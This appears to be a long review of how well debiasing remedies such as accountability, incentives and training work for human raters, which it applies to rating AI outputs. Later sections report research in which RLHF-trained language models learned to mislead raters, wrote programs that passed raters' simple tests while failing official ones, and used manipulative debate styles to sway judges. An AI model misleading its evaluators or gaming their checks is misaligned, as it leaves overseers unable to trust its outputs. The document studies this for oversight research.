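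The dilution result may still be right. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger found the effect again in 1996, although two of them had run the original study. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not reproduce Simonson and Staw's findings on failing projects, which shows that a well-known accountability result can disappear when other researchers repeat the study.

Small experiments that find no effect are also weak evidence. If two groups of 20 have the same average, the true difference could still be about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. Lerner and Tetlock's rule includes a category of errors that accountability does not change, and some errors could end up in that category because the experiments were too small to detect a change.

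### Paying a month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether students make these errors because little depends on their answers. They recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large incentives. Students first worked on one kind of problem for no bonus, then on a different kind for a maximum bonus randomly set at either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

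The problems tested four well-known errors, and all had right answers. In one, people had to work out what proportion of women who test positive in breast cancer screening have cancer. In the version that used whole numbers, 10 of every 1,000 women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 will test positive. So will 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The answer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is.

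Students who could win $130 spent about 40% longer on the problems than students who could win $1.30, but they made about as many errors in five of the six tasks. The researchers could rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even with the large bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues think high stakes make people rely less on intuition, which is enough to solve these puzzles, but that other problems need a way of reasoning many people don't have. This is close to Simonson and Nye's explanation of why accountability doesn't help people who ignore sample size.

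The results differed from the predictions of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students with graduate-level training in the subject. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by 25% between no bonus and the small one, and by another 25% between the small bonus and the large one. But the small bonus didn't even make students spend longer on the problems.

The experiment casts doubt on any remedy that works only by making raters try harder. But raters who expect to explain their judgments may think of objections that raters working for a bonus don't. More time could also help a rater who hasn't read an answer to the end, a problem these short puzzles didn't test.

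### Whether training lasts

Training might teach people the reasoning they lack. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared two kinds of training in two experiments. Some people watched a 30-minute video that explained three biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. Others played a detective game for about an hour, making decisions that tended to bring out the same biases. After each level, the game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems.

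The first experiment covered confirmation bias, over-attribution and the belief that one is less biased than other people. The second covered anchoring, assuming that others think as one does, and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, as in the Linda problem. Participants took a test before training, straight afterwards, and again online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far their overall bias scores fell.

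| | Game, straight afterwards | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight afterwards | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2 (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

Most of the improvement lasted for two or three months. In the first experiment it also extended to kinds of confirmation bias the game had not covered. People who watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight afterwards than people who played the game, but they committed more of them. A quiz on the names of biases would therefore be a poor test of whether training had worked on raters.

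The main weakness is that every participant received some training, so the experiments can show that the game did better than the video but not how much people would have improved without training. Participants answered similar questions three times and knew what the researchers were interested in, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. About 30% of the people recruited did not complete the follow-up.

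The wider evidence is less encouraging. Swaryandini and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of training, with 10,941 participants, and found a small average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, about 60% of trained people would do better than the average untrained person. The true average could be lower, because the reviewers judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they found some risk of publication bias. Some errors were hard to reduce, including judging by typicality, on which Morewedge and colleagues had reported large improvements. The review covers training, so its average can't be applied to accountability or written reasons.

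### Whether training carries over to other tasks

People who do better on a test of bias after an intervention may not make better decisions at work. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after an intervention, or had secretly measured it in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found only 12, of which 11 tested games or videos and one tested transfer to a realistic setting. They concluded that there was too little evidence that such interventions substantially improve real decisions. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) also describes transfer to real life as one of the main challenges in its field.

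According to Korteling and colleagues, people who played a debiasing game twice, 10 or 12 days apart, did no better on an immediate test than people who played it once. The benefit of the second session did not appear until 12 weeks later, so a programme that tested its raters only on the day of training would have missed it.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested transfer more directly. They offered the detective game to graduate business students in Paris, then measured the students' confirmation bias without telling them, through a case exercise in one of their ordinary courses. In the exercise, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw at a large cost. The engine sometimes failed in cold weather. One graph showed the temperatures at which it had failed, and another, drawn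 to a different scale, showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only students who compared the two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail that day.

The training helped, but 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game still made the worse choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not played it. The article describes trained students as 29% less likely to make that choice, but its own percentages give about 19%, which is also the figure in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science website.

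Students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, so those who went early may already have been better decision-makers. The difference remained after Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades and reasoning scores. They also compared students who played the game in the day before the case with those who played it in the day after, because the two groups should have been similar. The gap was even larger (50% against 86%), but the untrained group had only 14 students.

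The evidence that the effect lasted is weak. Of the students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, which is not significantly different from the 56.8% of students who had trained more recently. But the earlier group had only 57 students, and they also did not differ reliably from the untrained students. By a rough calculation, the lasting effect could be anything from a benefit of 24 percentage points to some harm.

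Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. If these arguments reflect how the students decided, the training worked differently from considering the opposite, which is meant to bring new objections to mind. But students may have written the arguments to justify a decision they had already made, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge.

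### Professionals

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti point out in *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions* that researchers have paid less attention to reducing biases in organisations than to documenting them. The existing studies of professionals have mixed results.

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and 118 master's students. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting data. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field. A 40-minute session reduced the bias by a similar amount in both groups.

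Training can therefore reduce bias in professionals, at least for an hour or so. The study had no untrained group, and the second test came straight after the session. After the training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to at least a third of the questions. People's estimates of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias, so a rating programme can't find the raters who need training by asking them.

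Accountability had less predictable effects on the advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing*, the 1999 simulation of a copy meeting. The staff first gave their own opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Expecting to justify their predictions made account managers and researchers rely more on the data, but creative staff rely on it less. Each group moved towards the style of judgment its own bosses valued.

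This agrees with the prediction that people conform to an audience whose views they know. Accountability pushed colleagues in the same meeting further apart, a drawback that an experiment with a single audience can't reveal. Accountable staff sensibly gave more weight to their own opinions when the research was not very informative. But they also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, whereas accountable students in the dilution experiment had become slightly less confident. Holding staff accountable could therefore mislead a supervisor who treats confidence as a sign of quality.

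Auditors are a useful test of the dilution effect because they routinely sort relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence and expect someone to review their work. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) replicated the effect among internal auditors. Earlier audit studies had found that accountability did not change the size of the effect, but this study found that it changed both the size and how often the effect occurred. The level of the person to whom auditors reported made no significant difference.

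The disagreement might come from small samples or differences between the tasks. Auditors may also be so used to review that those in the "not accountable" group still think as if someone will check their work, which would hide some of the effect. Experienced raters whose work is already spot-checked might respond just as weakly to a new accountability measure.

### Better judgment or different mistakes

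Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, explain why even a clear change in people's errors may not be an improvement. They imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are developing nuclear weapons but who make different errors. One raises the alarm on slight evidence because she fears missing a real threat. Another waits for strong evidence because he fears a false alarm. The third treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

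Analysts who are held accountable may only learn which mistake their bosses fear most. To make fewer mistakes overall, they need better information or a better way of using it.

The same applies to raters who decide whether an answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater accepts 77% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. Her supervisors start questioning her about every wrong answer she accepts, so she becomes stricter. Her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, falls to 7%, but she now accepts only 50% of right answers. If half of the answers are right, her overall accuracy falls from 77% to about 72%. Measuring only the false positive rate would make it look as though accountability had improved her judgment. Being stricter may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with advice about drug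 doses.

Tetlock and Mellers warn that organisations can also improve their scores without improving their work. Managers whose analysts answer for accuracy could add easy questions or reclassify errors as "almost right". Managers whose analysts answer for procedure could make their methods look rigorous to keep critics away.

Tetlock and Mellers also admit that nobody knows how predictable world politics is, or therefore how much analysts could improve. They propose cheap competitions in which different methods forecast the same events, covering rare and common events, stable and unstable conditions, and short and long periods. The 2014–15 forecasting tournament was a competition of this kind, though it did not take place inside an intelligence agency. Tetlock and Mellers expect that no method will work best in every situation, because the skills that help people predict a trade negotiator's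 next move may not help them predict the collapse of a state.

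## Why outputs trained to win approval are a harder test than laboratory materials

The beers in Simonson's tables and the facts about Robert did not change in response to students' judgments. If a remedy had taught students to ignore Robert's tennis, nobody would have rewritten his description to get around the remedy.

Training changes an AI system's answers in response to raters' choices. If raters learn to discount a confident tone, training favours whatever still wins approval, which might be accuracy or some other appealing feature. An answer from a system trained this way is therefore a harder test of a remedy for rater bias than a text written once for an experiment. There is little evidence on how much harder it is.

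### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged a system's answers before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (about 34 per puzzle).

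The researchers trained the question-answering system in two ways, each with a different reward model. One model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, the researchers rewarded the system when its program passed the two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

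The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the system had written an answer. The table shows the results in per cent and the change in approval in percentage points.

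| | False positive rate, before and after | All wrong judgments, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 | +6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 | +9.4 |
| Programs | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 | +14.3 |

Raters approved more of the system's answers after it was trained, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The false positive rate covers only questions that both versions of the system got wrong, so the trained version did not face a harder set. Raters also made more mistakes overall, so the extra wrong answers they accepted outnumbered any extra right ones.

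Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase in errors. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions before and after the system was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained system's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the system was trained.

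Wen and colleagues also trained the systems with a perfect reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed all the tests, and correctness rose. On a subset of 160 of the 250 questions, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and correctness rather than from training itself.

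Earlier researchers built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify misbehavior. It was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs on cue (99.3 on a scale where 50 is chance). A similar detector did little better than guessing on the systems that Wen and colleagues trained. A safeguard that works on errors researchers plant, as in laboratory materials, may therefore fail on errors that training produces.

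### What the system could not see

These systems were small even in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and argue that faults in the set-up made the effect much larger than it would otherwise have been. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by another AI model. The reward models were never given the passage at all, so they had no way to check whether an answer was right and could reward only how the argument sounded.

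Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three settings, which used the general reward model, and switched to a newer model that could take in the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but brought back the cut passages, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the cut passages.

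They did not rerun the programming task, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the puzzles.

Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer. Chandna and colleagues think a developer would treat both limits as bugs, but they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

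The human measurements still hold despite this criticism. Human raters with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers from the trained systems, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. The criticism puts in doubt how often ordinary training would produce such systems.

The rise in accuracy doesn't show what happened to the false positive rate either, because nobody asked raters to judge the wrong answers that remained. Wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, so if the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, raters would have accepted a wrong answer in about 20% of all cases instead of 24%. Users would be slightly better off overall, but people checking a wrong answer would be much less likely to catch it.

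Which side of the dispute applies to a rating programme depends on how many of its questions resemble the cut passages, where the system can't find the answer and the reward doesn't depend on getting it right. A rater can look up what a medicine's leaflet says, but she can't look up which of two business plans will succeed.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect of RLHF on different tasks. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of answers, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on a political neutrality benchmark, between about 4% and 10%. These figures measure the wording of answers, so they don't show how many people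 came to believe something false.

### Debates written to sway a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote the misleading material themselves. They studied debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it.

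The researchers had AI systems write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both drew on the same facts. In 64 of the debates, one side's later speeches used a style meant to exploit one of four weaknesses in judges: anchoring on an early interpretation, overlooking fallacies, being impressed by jargon, or preferring longer arguments. The side using the style was telling the truth in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of the truth.

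Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so switching which side was manipulated would change a side's share of votes by about 17 points. The four separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that such styles can sway judges, but it does not identify which ones do.

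Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side afterwards. Those who did had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them from it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have decided against a side for other reasons and then called it the biased one.

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). A remedy tested with only one speaking order could therefore appear to succeed or fail largely because of that order.

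Liu and colleagues screened their debates using six AI models as judges. They kept a manipulated debate if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and regenerated it otherwise. This selection probably made the average effect larger than it would be for unscreened debates. But the process never used human verdicts, and it stopped once a debate had passed. A system trained on the choices of thousands of raters would face much stronger selection, based on human judgments rather than those of AI models. Liu and colleagues say they did not study whether such styles emerge through training.

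The 8.6 points also aren't comparable with the 18 to 24 point rise in false positive rates in the 2024 experiment, because the 8.6 points are a shift between two sides that are each sometimes right, while the rise in false positives is an increase in how often raters accepted wrong answers.

### How persuasive current systems are

An experiment on political persuasion came closer to selecting outputs by their effect on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change someone's mind. A system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's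 mind most.

For open-source models, this selection shifted people's opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points. A small model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. For models that their developers had already trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

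Suppose replies vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of s, and a reward model's predictions correlate with their true persuasiveness at r. By a standard formula, choosing the reply the model rates highest out of 12 increases persuasiveness by about 1.6 × r × s, so halving s halves the gain. Even a poor reward model can have an effect, because any correlation above zero produces gains that add up over a conversation. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

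Other evidence suggests that training on preferences adds little to a model's persuasiveness. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 Americans to read either a neutral text or texts by one of four AI models on ten divisive questions. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, though with about 167 people per group, a gain of about 0.2 remains possible. Texts by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did, so the experiment may not have been very sensitive. Texts also persuade less than conversations, which moved people 41 to 52% more in the 2025 study.

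Current AI systems are already very persuasive, whatever training adds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points, while the AI systems moved it by about 13.

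The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong (r = 0.05).

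The participants were reading political arguments and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes, so raters might do better. But raters also have little time. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds to check each of 37 claims. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading is reassuring about elections but doesn't help a rating programme, which records a rater's choice while the effect is strongest.

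### Measuring a remedy after retraining

Suppose that raters accept 40% of a system's wrong answers. When they judge the same answers again using a remedy, they accept only 25% of the wrong ones. Developers then retrain the system on labels from raters who use the remedy, and those raters accept 35% of its new wrong answers. The reduction from the original 40% has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5.

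The figure that matters is the last one, the false positive rate among raters using a remedy after developers have retrained the system against them. None of the experiments described so far measured this rate.

The rate can climb back to 35% even if the raters use the remedy as well as ever. Suppose they can check the mistake in half of the old wrong answers but not in the other half. With the invented figures below, training can bring the rate back to 35% just by changing the proportions of these two kinds of wrong answer.

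| | Accepted without the remedy | Accepted with the remedy | Share of old wrong answers | Share of new wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes raters can check | 40% | 10% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Mistakes raters can't check | 40% | 40% | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Raters using the remedy accept 25% of wrong answers from the old mixture and 35% from the new one. Under the idealised e^(gap/λ) formula for RLHF, the gap is 0.3 if the scores are the acceptance rates, and a λ of 0.19 shifts the mixture from even odds to about five to one. A smaller λ lets the system drift further. At 0.1, the acceptance rate would rise to about 39%, and almost none of the remedy's benefit would remain.

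The same formula also gives a reason for optimism. If the system answers a question correctly half the time and raters using the remedy accept 80% of right answers, training with a λ of 0.19 would reduce wrong answers on that question from 50% to about 7%, because right answers earn more reward than either kind of mistake. This requires a system that can produce the right answer and a reward that can distinguish it from mistakes. The cut passages in the 2024 experiment removed both conditions, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues restored the passages. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where the system rarely finds the right answer and the mistake is hard to check.

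Training might have made the answers more misleading even without the remedy, and a fair comparison of the rates has to allow for that. If another round of training on ordinary raters' labels would have raised the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, then a rate of 35% with the remedy is 15 points lower than it would otherwise have been. A developer could check this by training a second copy of the system for just as long on labels from raters who don't use the remedy.

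Retraining may also make the system more accurate, and the remaining wrong answers will then tend to be on harder questions, where raters make more mistakes anyway. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only the questions that both versions got wrong. Counting the total number of wrong answers that raters accept also helps. If half of the old answers are wrong and raters accept 25% of those, they accept 12.5 wrong answers per 100 answers. If retraining cuts the share of wrong answers to 30% and raters accept 35% of those, they accept only 10.5.

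Ordinary raters should judge the new answers too. In the example, they would still accept 40% of the wrong ones. If they accepted 60% instead, the answers would have become more misleading to everyone. If they accepted only 30%, less than the 35% accepted by raters using the remedy, the remedy would have created a weakness that training exploited.

Full retraining is expensive, but a developer could approximate it by using a reward model to choose among 12 or more replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025. The developer would train the reward model on judgments from raters using the remedy, then have those raters judge the chosen replies. A remedy that failed this test would be unlikely to survive real training, but one that passed could still fail after real training because the test doesn't change the system itself.

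### What training can get round

Remedies seem most promising when they make raters check something the system doesn't control. A rater who checks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will find the same warning however developers train the system. An answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin will then lose, and the surest way for the system to regain the reward is to stop recommending it. The results with a perfect reward support this, since systems that earned nothing for wrong answers misled raters far less. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, although careful people may simply be more likely both to mention such evidence and to be right.

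But some checks are more thorough than others. The programmers in the 2024 experiment ran the programs on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs from the trained system could still pass them all. In one case, the trained system's program passed the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained system's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the official tests. Training had rewarded the system for passing simple tests like the ones programmers tend to write, so it learned to write programs that passed them. If raters always check the same things, a system could similarly learn to pass those checks with wrong answers. Varying what raters check, or letting them see a full source instead of a quotation chosen by the system, should make this harder.

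Other remedies mainly change what raters find appealing. If accountability makes raters favour answers that are easy to defend, training will reward answers for being easy to defend. Considering the opposite could have a similar weakness, because training could favour wrong answers that raters struggle to think of objections to, and that difficulty can make raters surer of their choice.

The persuasion studies give some reason to think that training wouldn't recover everything a remedy removes. Selecting replies for their effect on people added little to heavily trained models, and preference training added almost nothing in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues. But because a remedy removes some of what was winning approval, it may leave training more room to find a substitute than in a model already close to its limit.

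A remedy for rater bias may make raters check answers more carefully, or it may only change which answers appeal to them. Either effect could cut the false positive rate on a fixed set of answers from 40% to 25%, so a test on that set can't show which one occurred. This also applies to showing raters both sides of a question. The difference would appear only when the same raters judged answers from a system trained on their own choices.

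## Showing raters both sides of a question about an AI answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version of considering the opposite with people judging an AI system's answers. They had the system argue for both possible answers instead of asking people to think of objections. They cite the 1984 experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston as a reason to expect this to help.

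### Reading a case for each answer

In their Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could have known the answers. For each person, the researchers picked three questions that the AI system got right and one that it got wrong. Participants knew only that the system was right most of the time.

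The paper's method section lists the system as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, but its introduction to the study lists a GPT-4 model from June 2023. Both models are more than three years old.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them then read two arguments written by the system, one for each answer. Everyone could then question the system for as long as they liked before giving a new probability, but they could not look anything up elsewhere. A typical participant spent about seven minutes on a question. The researchers counted a participant as right if they gave the correct answer a probability above 50%.

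People were right 55% of the time before talking to the system. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The system alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers. The planned tests found no statistically significant benefit from the arguments, but by a rough calculation the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit.

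The arguments did seem to help on questions the system got wrong, where people who had read them were significantly more accurate (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on questions it got right. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole 4-point gap came from the quarter of questions the system got wrong, and the gap there was about 16 points. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

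The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the system's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the system had switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had caught the system contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Catching contradictions works less well on a system that is consistently wrong, and the researchers warn that it would probably fail against one that deceives competently.

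Half of the participants also knew that they would earn a £6 bonus if an AI system that imitated their way of asking questions became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. The offer had no significant effect, and nobody earned the bonus. This is weak evidence about paying raters to be right, because participants could hardly have known what would help an AI system on other questions.

### Distrust or better judgment

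People who read both arguments moved less towards the system's answer. On average, someone who started at 50% would have ended at about 74% after reading them and about 83% without them. The researchers did not detect that people were any more cautious when the system was wrong. Their caution looks like general distrust of the system, which is hard to reconcile with an improvement limited to its wrong answers.

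Both could be true because of how the study counted right answers. Dropping from 83% to 74% on a right answer doesn't change the verdict, since both are above 50%. But people in both groups were already less convinced by the system's wrong answers than by its right ones, so more of them were probably near 50%, where a little extra doubt changes the verdict. People who had read both arguments gave worse probabilities as measured by the Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), mainly because they were less sure of a system that was usually right. This loss would not show up in a programme that records only votes, but it would affect one that gives more weight to confident votes.

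Distrust alone doesn't improve labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and a rater accepts 96% of its right answers and 77% of its wrong ones. A remedy makes her warier, and she now accepts 93% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises 9 points on wrong answers and falls 3 points on right ones. Right answers are three times as common, so the changes cancel out (0.25 × 9 = 0.75 × 3), and she judges about 78% of all answers correctly before and after.

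| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rater correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 96% | 77% | 77.75% |
| Warier | 93% | 68% | 77.75% |
| Better at telling them apart | 96% | 68% | 80% |

Between the first two rows she just becomes stricter, like the rater in the earlier example whose supervisors questioned her about wrong answers. Only the last row shows better discrimination, meaning that she is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

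If an AI system is right a share m of the time, raters who lose 1 percentage point of accuracy on its right answers must gain m/(1 − m) points on its wrong ones to keep the same overall accuracy. That is 1 point if the system is right half the time, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A remedy that works by making raters suspicious will therefore look best on a poor system and could make raters less accurate on a good one.

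This kind of loss has appeared with AI judges. Recchia and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared AI judges that saw only a system's own case with ones that also saw a debate. Adding the debate helped when the system was wrong and hurt when it was right, with no consistent gain overall.

### Research that made people surer

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects, with more time and access to online research. For each question, a freelancer gave a probability, read an answer and explanation by gpt-4-0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4), and gave a second probability. They gave a final one after about 20 minutes of research without help from AI. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check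 its answer.

The list didn't make freelancers more accurate. Those who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so roughly 16 hours of research per person did no better than accepting every answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. Freelancers with the list moved just as far towards the model's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones.

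More worryingly, people in both groups were surer of the model's answer after looking things up, even when it was wrong. This also happened among freelancers who could earn $15 for each right answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, an explanation of a legal question might cite a real rule correctly but misapply it, and a freelancer who looked up the rule and found it might become more confident in the wrong answer.

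Alternatively, questions that mislead a language model may also mislead people who search the web, because the easily found pages point to the wrong answer. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers, which helps separate the two explanations. They were right 73% of the time, like everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw the model's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this evidence is inconclusive, but it suggests that seeing the model's answers made little difference to accuracy.

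### When to trust one's own knowledge

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. The researchers suggested that questioning the assistant closely had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on the factual questions, where conversations that ended in a right answer had fewer messages from the person than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6 on average, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment). They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. That would make the two together more accurate than either alone, even if nobody caught the assistant in a mistake.

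Conversations may have been long because the questions were hard, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the assistant was useless. On questions about a text, conversation length made no detectable difference. If the suggestion is right, the benefit depends on people knowing things that the system doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as systems improve. The 2025 studies covered topics that participants knew little about, and the advantage disappeared.

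### One adviser or two

Most research on two-sided argument compares a debate between two AI systems with a single AI adviser that argues for whichever answer the researchers assign. The adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always agrees with it scores 50%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested human judges on questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters could read the stories, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, and each argument was selected for persuasiveness from 16 generated versions. Judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after hearing one adviser and 88% after a debate. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

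*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 judges who started with strong opinions. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% when they saw a debate and fell from 61% to 60% when they had one adviser.

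Debate beat the single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views but by under 5 points among sceptics. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference among sceptics was significant (p = 0.2 in the text, p < 0.01 in a caption). The figure in the text seems more plausible, since each group had only 34 people. It is safer to conclude that debate helped on average, but not necessarily that it helped sceptics.

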